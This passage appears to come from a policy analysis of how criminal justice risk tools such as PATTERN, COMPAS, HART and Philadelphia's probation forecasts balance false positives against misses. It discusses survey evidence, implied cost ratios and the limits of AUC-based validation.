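Most Americans do not share Blackstone's preference for wrongful acquittals over wrongful convictions. In surveys of more than 12,000 people summarised by Garrett and Mitchell, 63% considered the two errors equally harmful, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and Independents took this view, as did at least half of respondents when asked about a particular crime, from rape to drunk driving.

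Taken literally, the answer means that k is 1. But people who call two errors equally bad may just be choosing the middle of a scale, or may refuse to accept either error. Garrett and Mitchell describe a case in which a defence lawyer wanted prospective jurors to rate their agreement with Blackstone's maxim. An appeals court similarly noted that jurors could disagree because they found any error unacceptable, or because they thought ten was too high or too low. Still, the answers do predict behaviour. In one of Garrett and Mitchell's studies, 58% of the people who prioritised avoiding false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who prioritised avoiding false convictions, given the same evidence.

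These surveys were about trials. In a survey experiment on risk assessment, 575 Americans read about a case and chose a cost ratio for it. The researchers randomly varied the stage of the criminal process and the seriousness of the offence. Respondents preferred more false positives than misses, which suggests a k above 1, but they tolerated fewer false positives than the cost ratios of existing tools allow. The seriousness of the offence affected their choices, as it should, but so did their skill with numbers, which suggests that some respondents did not fully understand what they were choosing.

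*Justice before expediency* reports three experiments, with 2,492 participants, that point the other way. They concern laws against "proxy crimes", which are acts that may be harmless in themselves but are banned because people who do them often commit a more serious offence. One example of such a law is a travel ban meant to catch terrorists. These laws resemble flags from a risk tool because both pick people out by a sign that is sometimes wrong. Participants' attitudes depended mainly on how many innocent people the law would convict, and much less on how many guilty people it would miss. This suggests a low k, although a criminal conviction has heavier consequences than most flags.

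In six experiments with 3,484 American adults, people were more willing to accept mistaken punishments in principle, before any had occurred, than in practice afterwards. An agency that based its cutoff on a survey could therefore find that the same public objected once mistakes had occurred.

In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, Monahan and Silver (2003) asked 26 judges how high the risk of violence must be to justify committing someone to a psychiatric hospital for a short time. Given five classes of risk, the judges as a group set the threshold at the third, where the likelihood of a violent act was 26%. If only errors have costs, their k was at least 2.8 (0.74/0.26), and the risk in the class below would give the upper limit. But the judges varied greatly, and a single figure for the group doesn't show that some would commit a person whom others would release.

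### Weighing jail against crime

Stevenson and Mayson asked people to imagine suffering both harms, a method they call relative harm valuation. For example, they asked how long a stay in jail would do as much harm as a burglary, and whether the respondent would rather spend a month in jail or be burgled. Stevenson explains in the University of Virginia School of Law's *The High Cost of Pretrial Detention* that the method began when the two of them tried to find their own balance points between jail and crime.

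They combine the answers with two principles they draw from the law. The first is that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. The second is that the harm to the detained person counts in full, because the law forbids punishment before trial.

Economists more often value crimes by asking what people would pay to avoid them. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson, Mayson and two others explain the method they developed, which compares crimes with time in jail, and object that a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm. The choice of unit can also change which crime ranks as worse. In an American survey, the amounts households would pay to reduce crime implied a value of about $60,000 for each serious assault and $213,000 for each armed robbery. Stevenson and Mayson's median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as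 a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. An armed robbery is thus more than three times as bad as a serious assault when measured in dollars, but a robbery is only a tenth as bad as an aggravated assault when measured in days of jail. Some of the difference must arise because not all robberies are armed and because the households were valuing a reduction in crime across their whole community.

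If the harm of a jail stay grows in proportion to its length, the medians show how many crimes a detention must prevent, on average, to do as much good as harm.

| Length of detention | Burglaries | Robberies | Aggravated assaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 3 days | 3 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 14 days | 14 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| 30 days | 30 | 10 | 1 |

For a person who would commit at most one such crime, a figure below 1 is also the threshold probability. A court could hold someone for two weeks if the chance of an aggravated assault in those two weeks was above 47%. Stevenson and Mayson use a round 50% in The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*. For a month in jail, the threshold is 100%, so preventing an assault that was certain to happen would only balance the harm of the detention. The cost ratio is then 0, because a correct detention does as much harm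 as the crime it prevents.

Real predictions fall far short of these thresholds. In a validation study of COMPAS, even the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of being rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month each to prevent one violent offence, which would be worthwhile only if that offence was as bad as 40 aggravated assaults. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose detention would pass the law's test. Yet almost 500,000 people are awaiting trial in American jails on any given day.

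A fortyfold gap leaves room for a good deal of error, but two corrections could together close it. I use invented figures to illustrate both. First, arrests understate violence. If police made an arrest for only one violent offence in four, the monthly risk would be about 10% and the gap would be tenfold. Second, violent offences include killings, whose harm one can't infer from the medians for burglary, robbery and assault. If one violent offence in 100 was a killing, and a killing was as bad as 1,000 assaults, the average violent offence would be as bad as about 11 assaults. Either correction alone would leave detention unjustified, but together they would just close the gap, since 10% of 11 is 1.1. Police presumably make arrests for a larger share of killings than of assaults, which would make the combined correction smaller. Still, the case against detaining the riskiest defendants depends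 heavily on how one values rare and very serious crimes.

The medians seem fairly stable. Nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and about another third said that they or a loved one had been a victim of crime. Both groups gave almost the same median answers as the whole sample. The figure for robbery is less certain, because *Choosing Freedom* describes the typical respondent as equating robbery with one day in jail instead of three. It also describes a parallel study in which Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender.

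A median also hides disagreement. Mossman and Hart (1993), in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, ran two early pilot studies of this kind. Most of their subjects would rather spend three days in a psychiatric hospital against their will than face an attacker with a knife, but a substantial minority preferred the attack. A policy based on the majority's answer would force hospitalization on some people who consider it the greater harm.

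Respondents may also overlook consequences after release. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2016), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, warn that detention on minor charges may lead innocent people to plead guilty to get out of jail. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, adds that detained defendants are less likely to have a job or to use the social safety net for several years after their arrest. Crime has indirect costs too, because it frightens people who are not its victims. Stevenson and Mayson left out such indirect costs, along with the public cost of jails and policing. They expect these costs to fall on both sides and not to change the main result.

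### Inferring a ratio from a cutoff

Even an agency that has never discussed costs has a cutoff, and that cutoff implies a range for k, as the counts for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide showed. Flagging tool A's medium band breaks even at a k of 2.67, and flagging its low band breaks even at 9.6, so a court that flags the high and medium bands but not the low one must have a k between those two values.

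Finer scores give a narrower range for k. On PATTERN's general scale for men, 39 points is low risk and 40 is medium. If 25% of men with 39 points reoffended and 26% of men with 40 points did, the cutoff would imply a k between 2.8 and 3.

The method is useful for exposing inconsistency. If the same court used tool B for the same purpose and flagged only the high band, the court's k would have to be between 0.46 and 4.8. Both practices make sense if k is between 2.67 and 4.8. If the two ranges did not overlap, no single view of the harms could justify both cutoffs, and the court would have to change one of them or explain why the cases differed.

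The range of cost ratios implied by an agency's cutoff describes what the agency does but can't justify it. It reflects the agency's values only if the staff who chose the cutoff knew the rearrest rates and were trying to minimise the harm from errors. If they copied the cutoff from another county, they didn't choose the ratio it implies.

Incomplete records also distort the range. Suppose that police arrest half of the people who reoffend and nobody who doesn't. Then 180 of the 330 people in A's medium band reoffend, as do 100 of the 530 in the low band. The same cutoff now implies a k between 0.83 and 4.3. A court that believed it was counting a miss as at least 2.67 false positives might be counting it as less than one.

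### Different events and different responses

A ratio that suits one decision can be badly wrong for another, even if nobody's values change. Take someone who agrees with the median respondent that a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault. For a month's detention, that person's k is 0. Now suppose that the court could order a month of weekly meetings with a probation officer instead, that the meetings are a hundredth as bad as jail, and that they prevent one assault in five. Ordering them is worthwhile if

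p × 0.2 > 0.01, which is the same as p > 5%

The threshold probability is 5% and k is 19. The person's view of assault and jail is the same in both cases, but the response is much milder and doesn't always work.

The cost ratio depends as much on the event being predicted as on the response. A missed court date wastes the court's and witnesses' time, whereas a violent crime can kill someone. The Public Safety Assessment scores the two separately, and a locality that used one cost ratio for both would either treat violence too lightly or impose heavy restrictions to avoid postponed hearings. Even among missed court dates, a defendant who forgets a hearing is a smaller problem than one who flees. Stevenson and Mayson think few defendants today pose a true risk of flight.

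When the response is an offer of treatment, a false positive may do the person some good, and the main harm is to whoever would otherwise have had the place. In federal prisons, a medium or high PATTERN rating both hinders early release and helps a prisoner get into a programme. A false positive does the prisoner serious harm when the rating is used to decide release but may help when it is used to assign programme places, so the prison service has good reason to use a different cutoff for each.

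People don't seem to apply a single cost ratio across their own decisions. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice reports that people's attitudes to the two kinds of error affected whether they would identify a suspect as an eyewitness, but had little effect on whether they would call the police about a stranger at a door.

False positives mostly harm defendants and their families, while misses mostly harm victims. *Risky Business* notes that a person wrongly labeled "high risk" may suffer from the stigma as well as the loss of rights. Judges bear little of either harm, but the public can blame them for a crime by someone they released, while nobody can identify a detained person who would have been harmless. A ratio inferred from judges' decisions may therefore include the cost of bad publicity to the judge.

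Stevenson and Mayson suspect that the system implicitly gives less weight to the welfare of detained people than to that of potential victims. They suggest this may be partly because accused people are disproportionately Black, brown and poor. By their figures, someone who accepted the survey's medians and treated each violent offence as an aggravated assault could justify detaining everyone in the top COMPAS group for a month only by giving a detainee's suffering at most a fortieth of the weight of a victim's.

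They find it hard to dismiss one argument for a discount, that arrested people may be partly to blame for the risk they pose. They answer that the presumption of innocence rules this out before trial. That answer does not apply to prisoners seeking parole, because a court has already established their guilt. A parole board could therefore defend a higher k than a bail court for the same crime and length of detention.

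### Objections to a stated ratio

Some people deny that liberty and safety can be put on one scale. The surveys show that most people can compare jail with crime when the choice is about their own lives. But a person who would accept three days in jail to avoid an assault could still think it wrong for the state to jail a stranger for three days to spare them one. Better questions about respondents' own preferences wouldn't close this gap in the argument from harm valuation. Still, not every comparison is arbitrary, since hardly anyone would deny that an unnecessary reminder about a court date is less bad than an assault.

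A more radical objection is that the state may never lock up a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime, however likely the crime is. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people hold this view, including the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. They reply that governments already detain people on this basis before trial, in civil commitment and in immigration detention, and that the Supreme Court has long allowed it. Their reply describes the law, which they take as given without endorsing it, and doesn't answer the moral objection. Someone who holds this view would flag nobody for detention at any score, as would a court whose k was 0. The objection doesn't apply to reminders or voluntary treatment, and it has little force against a programme like Virginia's, which used risk scores to keep people out of prison.

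A cost ratio can also give a false impression of precision. Once "k = 4" appears in a policy document, it can look like a measurement, even if it is only the middle of a set of widely scattered opinions. Lawyers, for example, mistakenly derived an exact threshold of 91% from Blackstone's maxim. An agency can reduce this danger by stating a range and checking whether its decision changes within it.

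The main reply to all three objections is that every cutoff implies a ratio, whether or not anyone states it. Stevenson and Mayson add that an unexamined appeal to costs and benefits can hide judgements about whose welfare counts, or decisions that officials make for their own protection. The point about cutoffs is a strong reply to an agency that defends its cutoff while insisting that nobody can compare the harms, because the agency compares them every day by using that cutoff, but it is a poor reply to people who reject preventive detention altogether, since they propose no cutoff for it.

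The reply also doesn't show that anyone believes the implied ratio is right. If Virginia's sentencing commission had aimed to divert 15% or 35% of nonviolent offenders instead of 25%, its cutoff would have implied a different k, even if nobody's view of prison or crime had changed.

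## Forecasting tools built around a stated cost ratio

Some developers ask officials for a cost ratio before building a tool, so that nobody has to infer one from the cutoff later. Richard Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, did this with Geoffrey Barnes and other colleagues for Philadelphia's probation and parole department. Barnes later helped the police in Durham, England, build a similar tool. Both agencies found it easy to say that a miss is worse than a false positive, but turning that view into forecasts proved much harder.

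### Three ways to build in the costs

A developer can build a cost ratio into a tool by weighting the training data, changing the mix of cases in it, or moving the cutoff after training.

Weighting means counting each person who had the event k times. In the medium band of the invented tool A, police rearrest 90 people and not the other 240. At k = 4 the 90 count as 360, which is 60% of the weighted total, so a model that predicts the more common outcome will flag the band. In the low band, 50 people count as 200 against 480, and the model will not flag it. A court that applied the threshold probability of 20% to the ordinary rearrest rates, 27% and 9%, would make the same decisions. In general, weighting turns a probability p into

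p′ = k × p / (k × p + 1 − p)

and p′ is above one half exactly when p is above 1/(1 + k).

Sampling has the same effect if the developer draws people with the event at k times the rate of the others. Drawing equal numbers from the two groups sets k at (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. This is the same exchange rate that the AUC of a single cutoff implies. If the base rate is 1%, a developer who balances the groups for convenience sets k at 99.

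All three methods flag the same people if the model can learn each person's true probability and has enough data. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, reweight cases to build unequal costs into both logistic regression and machine learning. With real data, the methods can flag different people. A model that is too simple fits some people badly, and the weights influence which ones. This can help, as it seems to have done for the breast cancer model that Flores and colleagues adjusted during training for a threshold of 2%. Sampling can also waste information if a developer balances a rare event by discarding most of the other cases.

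Moving the cutoff avoids retraining the model when k changes. A judge who disagrees with the agency's ratio can apply another one to the same probabilities. A weighted model would give 60% for tool A's medium band, where the real rate is 27%, and a judge who took 60% as the real rate and then applied a cost ratio would count the cost of misses twice.

### Forecasting murder in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department supervised about 50,000 people, and an officer in one of its geographic units typically had 150 to 200 of them. In 2005 the department asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to forecast murder. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) forecast whether a person would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years of starting supervision. About 1% of their more than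 66,000 cases led to such a charge.

The cost ratio came from conversations with the department's officials, who considered a miss very serious but were not much troubled by false positives. A false positive would mainly mean paying for extra services, which might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pushed for a number, the officials broadly agreed on a ratio of 10.

The researchers then trained a random forest on 30,000 cases. A random forest consists of hundreds of decision trees, each grown on its own random sample. A tree divides people into smaller and smaller groups, for instance by age or past convictions, and then predicts one outcome for each group. The forest forecasts the outcome that most of its trees predict. Berk and colleagues accounted for the unequal costs by sampling people with and without a murder charge at different rates. These rates only roughly determined the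 balance of errors, so the researchers had to find suitable rates by trial and error.

Among the other 33,190 cases, the forest flagged 2,340 people. Prosecutors charged 147 of them with murder or attempted murder, so 94% of the flags were wrong. The forest missed 198 others who were charged, so it caught 43% of the total. Berk and colleagues stress that the flagged group was far more dangerous than the caseload as a whole, and its charge rate was indeed higher, at 6.3% compared with 1%.

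They judged whether they had met the officials' request by counting errors. In the training data there were about 9.5 false positives for each miss, which they considered very close to the target of 10 to 1. But the officials had given a ratio of costs, not of errors. DeKay had warned against confusing the two in readings of Blackstone's maxim.

Seed (2009), in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, a letter to the journal that published the forecasts, calculated that the officials' ratio of k = 10 implies a threshold probability of 9.1%. The average flagged person had a risk of only 6.3%, so flagging did more harm than good overall by the department's own standard. The losses on the test cases are as follows.

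| Whom the department flags | False positives | Misses | Loss at k = 10 | Loss at k = 15 | Loss at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 345 | 3,450 | 5,175 | 34,500 |
| The forest's high-risk group | 2,193 | 198 | 4,173 | 5,163 | 21,993 |
| Everybody | 32,845 | 0 | 32,845 | 32,845 | 32,845 |

The flags break even at a k of about 15. Seed's letter contains some errors. It gives the risk in the flagged group of the training data as 12%, but the counts give 7%, and a true figure of 12% would have undermined his objection. His totals are nearly right, however, and they support his conclusion. He suspected that a ratio of 10 was too low for a murder, and he did not conclude that the department should ignore the forecasts. At k = 100, the flags reduce the loss by more than a third.

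Seed also defended logistic regression, which Berk and colleagues had dismissed because it flagged only two of the 30,000 people in the training data. The model flagged people only if their risk was above 50%, a cutoff that suits k = 1. Even so, its loss at k = 10 was 3,211, lower than the forest's 3,614. A fair test would have used a cutoff of 9.1%, but Seed did not have the data to run one.

Unsolved murders weaken his criticism of the forest. Berk and colleagues say that fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appear to lead to an arrest. If prosecutors charged only half of the people responsible, whatever their risk score, then about 294 of the flagged people committed or attempted murder and 2,046 did not. That would be about seven false positives for each true positive, few enough for the flags to be worthwhile at k = 10.

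Berk and colleagues also tried other ratios, and those between 7 and 12 did not change the results enough for anyone involved to express misgivings. This is weak evidence that the exact ratio is unimportant, because it is based on people's reactions and not on how many forecasts changed. Judged by the recorded charges, the published flags are worse than flagging nobody at every ratio in that range.

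The department set up a special unit for the flagged group, with fewer than 20 people per officer. It offered cognitive behavioural therapy to those who needed it and help with health, literacy and job skills. A k of 10 or more is easy to defend for such a response. But Philadelphia's judges also asked for the murder forecasts for bail decisions, where a false positive could put someone in jail. A forest trained for the special unit would apply the officials' tolerance of false positives to those decisions, although they had expressed it with extra services in mind.

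### A ratio set by the number of places

The murder forecasts put people who went on to commit rape or robbery in the same class as people who committed no crime. The department wanted a broader forecast for everyday use, and from 2009 it ran every new case through a random forest with three classes. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) defines high risk as a forecast of at least one serious offence (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime) within two years. Moderate risk is a forecast of lesser offences only, and low risk is a forecast of no offences.

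The department's leaders first gave a cost ratio of 10 for the high-risk class. The resulting model put far more people in that class than the department could supervise. The leaders had worked out that they could handle at most about 15% of the caseload as high risk, so the researchers tried lower ratios until the class was small enough. The researchers built at least 30 forests and put three into service, Models A, B and C. For Model C, Barnes and Hyatt report a "final cost ratio" of about 2.6 and say that the department deemed a miss that many times as costly as a false positive.

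That figure is again a ratio of errors, 11,700 false positives to 4,468 misses. It comes from the data used to build the model, although each tree was tested only on cases left out of its own sample. Barnes and Hyatt also tested Model C on cases from 2001 that were not used to build it.

| High-risk forecasts of Model C | Data used to build it | 2001 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 119,935 | 15,088 |
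| Flagged, serious offence | 7,112 | 472 |
| Flagged, no serious offence | 11,700 | 1,781 |
| Not flagged, serious offence | 4,468 | 878 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 62% | 79% |
| False positives per miss | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| False positives per true positive | 1.6 | 3.8 |

On the 2001 cases, the model identified 35% of the people who committed a serious offence, compared with 61% in the original data. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that this is because the two samples differed slightly. Another likely reason is that the 119,988 cases in the original sample came from only 71,976 people. When someone started two cases a few months apart, a tree could be trained on one and tested on the other, which had much the same history and often the same outcome.

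If a miss were 2.6 times as bad as a false positive, the department should have flagged nobody, judging by the 2001 results. The loss would have been 3,510, compared with 4,064 with Model C's flags. At the leaders' original ratio of 10, the flags are worthwhile because they reduce the loss from 13,500 with nobody flagged to 10,561. The department's use of the model therefore makes more sense if its leaders still held something like their original view but lacked the staff to act on it fully.

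Barnes and Hyatt tested all three models on the 2001 cases, so their results show the effect of changing the balance of errors. As the leaders grew more comfortable with a large high-risk caseload, the share of cases flagged rose from 12.0% with Model A to 14.9% with Model C. By their percentages, Model C correctly flagged about 68 more people who committed serious offences than Model A did, but also produced about 370 more false positives. Flagging the additional cases was worthwhile if k was above about 5.5, which is well above 2.6 and well below 10. The comparison is rough because the models also used different information about each person.

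The department needed a cost ratio to decide whether a limit of 15% was enough, though not to choose between models, because the limit fixed the number of high-risk places. If the leaders believed that a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, they had an argument for more high-risk places, or for a cheaper form of supervision that could reach more people, but lowering the ratio to fit the available staff hid that argument.

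The department reorganised itself around the forecasts. Each risk class got its own division, and a fourth division ran specialised programmes that judges could order. Previously, most people had met an officer for 10 to 15 minutes a month, whatever their risk. In a randomised trial, lighter supervision did not increase offending among low-risk people, and a trial with the high-risk group was under way in 2012. Staff often objected to particular forecasts, but the department's leaders insisted that staff follow them. As a standing exception, the department moved anyone with a history of sexual offending from low to moderate risk.

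Barnes and Hyatt argue that many false positives were people who offended later than forecast. Of the people flagged in the 2001 cases, 21% committed a serious offence within two years, 36% within five and nearly 45% within eight. The later offences suggest that the flags identified risky people more accurately than the two-year figure implies, but they hardly justify the supervision, which could not prevent an offence committed years after it ended.

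### The Durham police tool

In Durham, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) advised custody officers, who decide what happens to a suspect after an arrest. It was a random forest with the same two-year horizon as the Philadelphia model and nearly the same three classes. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that Cambridge researchers and the police built it from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, using 34 facts about each suspect. A forecast of moderate risk could make a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that aimed to reduce reoffending without taking people to court.

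*Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) explains that the police force itself decided the relative costs of the errors. The force considered the worst error to be a low-risk forecast for someone who goes on to commit a serious offence. Urwin, who was the force's head of criminal justice, tested the tool on 14,882 custody events from 2013 and reported a 2% rate for this error. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* restated this as the system being "98% accurate" at avoiding the most dangerous error.

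The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that rated everybody low risk would be about 89% accurate by the same standard, given that a serious offence followed about 11% of custody events within two years. A tool that rated everybody moderate would be 100% accurate. The figure also leaves out people whom HART rated moderate and who then committed a serious offence. In the 2013 data, HART rated 52.7% of the people who committed a serious offence as high risk, down from 72.6% in the data used to build it. Overall accuracy fell less, from 68.5% to 62.8%.

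A general preference for caution also suits Checkpoint poorly. When the tool rated a low-risk suspect as moderate, it erred on the side of caution and may have made the suspect eligible for a programme they didn't need. When it rated a moderate-risk suspect as high, it also erred on the side of caution, but this could deny the suspect the chance to avoid prosecution. These two mistakes need separate costs because the harm to the suspect doesn't simply grow with the size of the overestimate.

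The force later compared HART with its own custody officers in a two-year pilot. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%, according to Thompson (2022), *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. These figures don't show whether HART was better at avoiding the errors that the force most feared. Durham seems to have stopped using HART, since *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, an ethics review, describes it as "previously developed and used" by the force.

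### Domestic violence

Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016) also built unequal costs into a model, in *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*. They trained a random forest on over 28,000 domestic violence cases in a large American city to help magistrates decide whom to release soon after arrest. They required strong evidence before the forest forecast that someone was a good risk, because many of those involved thought it far worse to release a violent person than to detain a harmless one. About 20% of the people whom magistrates released were arrested again for domestic violence within two years. If magistrates had released only those with a good forecast, the rate could have been as low as 10%.

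The value of that improvement depends on how many people the magistrates would detain to achieve it. Suppose police would rearrest 200 of 1,000 people if all were released, and detaining some of them would halve the rearrest rate among those released, from 20% to 10%. If magistrates released 800 people, they would detain 120 who would have been rearrested and 80 who would not. If they released only 500, they would detain 150 who would have been rearrested and 350 who would not. Counting only errors, detaining the forecast group is better than releasing everybody if k is above 0.67 in the first case and above 2.3 in the second.

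Berk and his co-authors also say that conventional tools treat all forecasting errors the same, but an agency can correct this in a calibrated tool by moving the cutoff. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago makes the more modest point that conventional accuracy may be the wrong target, in discussing another domestic abuse model trained with unequal costs.

### Disputes over the balance

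A common worry about these tools is that they protect the public at the expense of the people they score. Berk and colleagues accept that many would find the false positive rate of the murder forecasts far too high to justify punishment or extra restraint. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, notes that existing tools are typically wrong in over half of their high-risk ratings, while about 9% of the people they rate low risk offend. It argues that the right balance depends on how one weighs different moral values. Oswald and colleagues ask any police force whose tool takes a precautionary approach to misses to consider how it can justify that approach.

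Hyatt, one of the builders, told the National Institute of Justice that people throughout criminal justice already judge how risky someone is, and that a statistical tool can make those judgements fairer and more consistent. Berk and colleagues add that informal forecasts also produce false positives, which nobody counts, whereas a statistical forecast is "transparent and debatable". This is a good answer to anyone who would prefer officials to rely on instinct, but not to someone who accepts the forecasts and thinks that 10 is the wrong ratio, or that people on probation should have had a say in it.

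Seed's letter supports the claim that such forecasts are open to challenge. Without access to the data, he used only the stated ratio and the published counts of errors to show that the two were inconsistent. He could not have done this with an AUC. But his challenge did not lead to a correction, and three years later Barnes and Hyatt still presented a ratio of errors as the department's view of the costs.

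## How the AUC is used to defend tools in service

Few of the tools that courts and prisons use come with a stated cost ratio. Most validation studies of sentencing tools report the AUC as their only measure of performance, according to a 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues, cited by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) collects AUCs from several reviews. For six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS, a 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. An older meta-analysis of 68 studies in 13 countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences. Very few validation studies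 report calibration.

Much of the spread in the small studies is probably chance. If a study follows 100 people and police rearrest 20 of them, a tool whose true AUC is 0.70 could easily score from 0.56 to 0.84, by Hanley and McNeil's formula for the margin of error. With 500 people and 100 rearrests, the range is about 0.64 to 0.76, still wide enough to cover most of the differences between competing tools.

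A tool with an AUC in the published range can be nearly worthless to one court and clearly useful to another, depending on the cost ratio. The best and worst pretrial tools in the 2021 review had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.64. Suppose that police rearrest 20% of defendants, and that the scores of people with and without a new arrest follow two bell curves of the same width. If a missed rearrest counts as much as a false flag (k = 1), a court that flags nobody has a loss of 200 per 1,000 defendants. With the best possible cutoff, the better tool reduces this to about 193, and the worse one leaves it at about 200. If a missed rearrest counts four times as much as a false flag (k = 4), flagging nobody gives a loss of 800, which the two tools reduce to 532 and 640.

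### PATTERN and the claim to be "15% more predictive"

The federal prison tool PATTERN has an unusually full public record because the First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review it every year. The department launched the tool in its report *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019), where it promised to make the law's benefits widely available while maintaining "predictive reliability". The developers, quoted by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, relied on the AUC as their "primary metric". The first version had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.80, roughly 15% higher than the average for several other tools, and the developers called PATTERN "15% more predictive".

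That percentage has no clear meaning. If PATTERN's AUC is 0.78 and that is 15% higher than the other tools' average, their average is about 0.68. But a useless tool has an AUC of 0.5, so PATTERN's lead over chance is 57% larger than theirs. PATTERN also puts 32% fewer pairs in the wrong order. All three percentages describe the same two AUCs, and none of them shows how many people a prison would wrongly flag.

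The comparison also assumes that the people each tool scored were equally hard to rank. An AUC tends to be higher when those people differ more from one another, since it is easier to rank a teenager with ten convictions above a pensioner with one than to rank two similar people. PATTERN's AUC varies with the population. In the National Institute of Justice's 2024 review, the men's general scale has an AUC of 0.860 for Asian men and 0.734 for Native American men. By the developers' arithmetic, the same scale, with the same points, is 17% more predictive for the first group than for the second. The violent scale has an AUC of 0.770 among all men and 0.752 among those the law allows to earn the extra release credits.

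In its *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, the Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, calls the AUC "less useful for gauging the accuracy of a risk tool" in practice and acknowledges that it gives no information about the accuracy of a high-risk label. The review therefore also reports how many people in each risk band reoffended. About 15% of the people in the development data had a new arrest for violence within three years. Among men whom the current version would have rated high risk for violence, the figure was 35%, so nearly two thirds of them had no such arrest. In the group released in the year to September 2019, the corresponding figure was 39%.

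The reviewers warn that this error rate "could have important implications". They also point out that although 96% of the women with minimum or low ratings for violence had no violent arrest, someone who predicted no violence by any woman would be right 95% of the time. The summaries of the 2021 and 2024 reviews nevertheless give the AUCs as their first evidence of accuracy.

### A critics' estimate of PATTERN's errors

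Critics attacked this reliance on the AUC early. Cyphert (2020), in *Reprogramming Recidivism*, called the AUC a "weak proxy for accuracy". Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues agree, but then use the AUC to estimate how often PATTERN is wrong. From a base rate of 15% and an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, they infer that the violent scale is wrong in about 7.5% of cases on average. They add that a tool with an error rate this low could still miss half of the people with a violent arrest.

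The true error rate is much higher. If the scores follow two bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.775 means that their centres are 1.07 standard deviations apart. At a base rate of 15%, the cutoff with the fewest errors then gives about 13 false positives and 129 misses per 1,000 people. That is an error rate of 14.2%, only slightly lower than the 15% from flagging nobody.

The gap comes from an assumption that the critics state but that real scores don't satisfy. Their figure uses a formula by Cortes and Mohri, which averages the AUC over every possible ranking with a given number of errors, treating all of these rankings as equally likely. If 150 of 1,000 people have a violent arrest and a cutoff produces 75 errors, there are far more ways to place missed people among the 900 or so who are not flagged than to place false positives among the fewer than 100 who are. The typical ranking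 therefore has about 69 misses and 6 false positives. Such a tool would flag 87 people, and 81 of them (93%) would have a violent arrest, which is a far higher share than any tool for predicting violence achieves.

The formula also allows the people a tool misses to score anywhere below the cutoff, including at the very bottom. Each person missed near the bottom ranks below hundreds of harmless people, so a tool with very few errors can have an AUC of only 0.77. With real scores, people just below a cutoff are nearly as risky as those just above it, and errors tend to cluster near the cutoff. It takes many more of these errors to lower the AUC to 0.77.

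The 2024 review gives enough detail to check the error rate directly. Of the 35,136 men it covers, 6,655 (18.9%) had a new violent arrest within three years.

| Whom the prison service flags | False positives | Misses | Share of men misclassified | Loss at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 6,655 | 19% | 26,620 |
| High | 6,210 | 2,727 | 25% | 17,118 |
| Medium and high | 10,849 | 1,486 | 35% | 16,793 |
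| Everybody | 28,481 | 0 | 81% | 28,481 |

At the cutoff that decides whether a man can earn the extra credits, the scale misclassifies 35% of the men, nearly five times the critics' figure. That error rate isn't a good argument against PATTERN, though, because it counts a miss and a false positive as equally bad. At k = 4, flagging the medium and high bands gives the lowest loss in the table, even though it produces almost twice as many errors as flagging nobody.

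### Cutoffs that moved while the AUC stayed the same

The department has changed PATTERN's cutoffs several times. The developers first set them as multiples of the base rate. On the violent scales, for example, the high-risk threshold was 1.33 times the base rate in the original version and twice the base rate in the next. At a base rate of 15%, those multiples give risks of 20% and 30%. If those risks were threshold probabilities, k would have dropped from 4 to 2.3.

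The National Institute of Justice's reviewers noticed that the share of prisoners in each band had hardly changed and concluded that the developers had apparently chosen the multiples to produce those shares. Nobody had announced a new view of violence or imprisonment that would explain the choice. When the reviewers rebuilt the tool in 2021 to correct errors in the data, they set the new cutoffs to reproduce the same shares. The chosen size of each band therefore determined the balance between false positives and misses.

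In April 2022 the attorney general raised the cutoffs on the general scales without changing how prisoners earn points.

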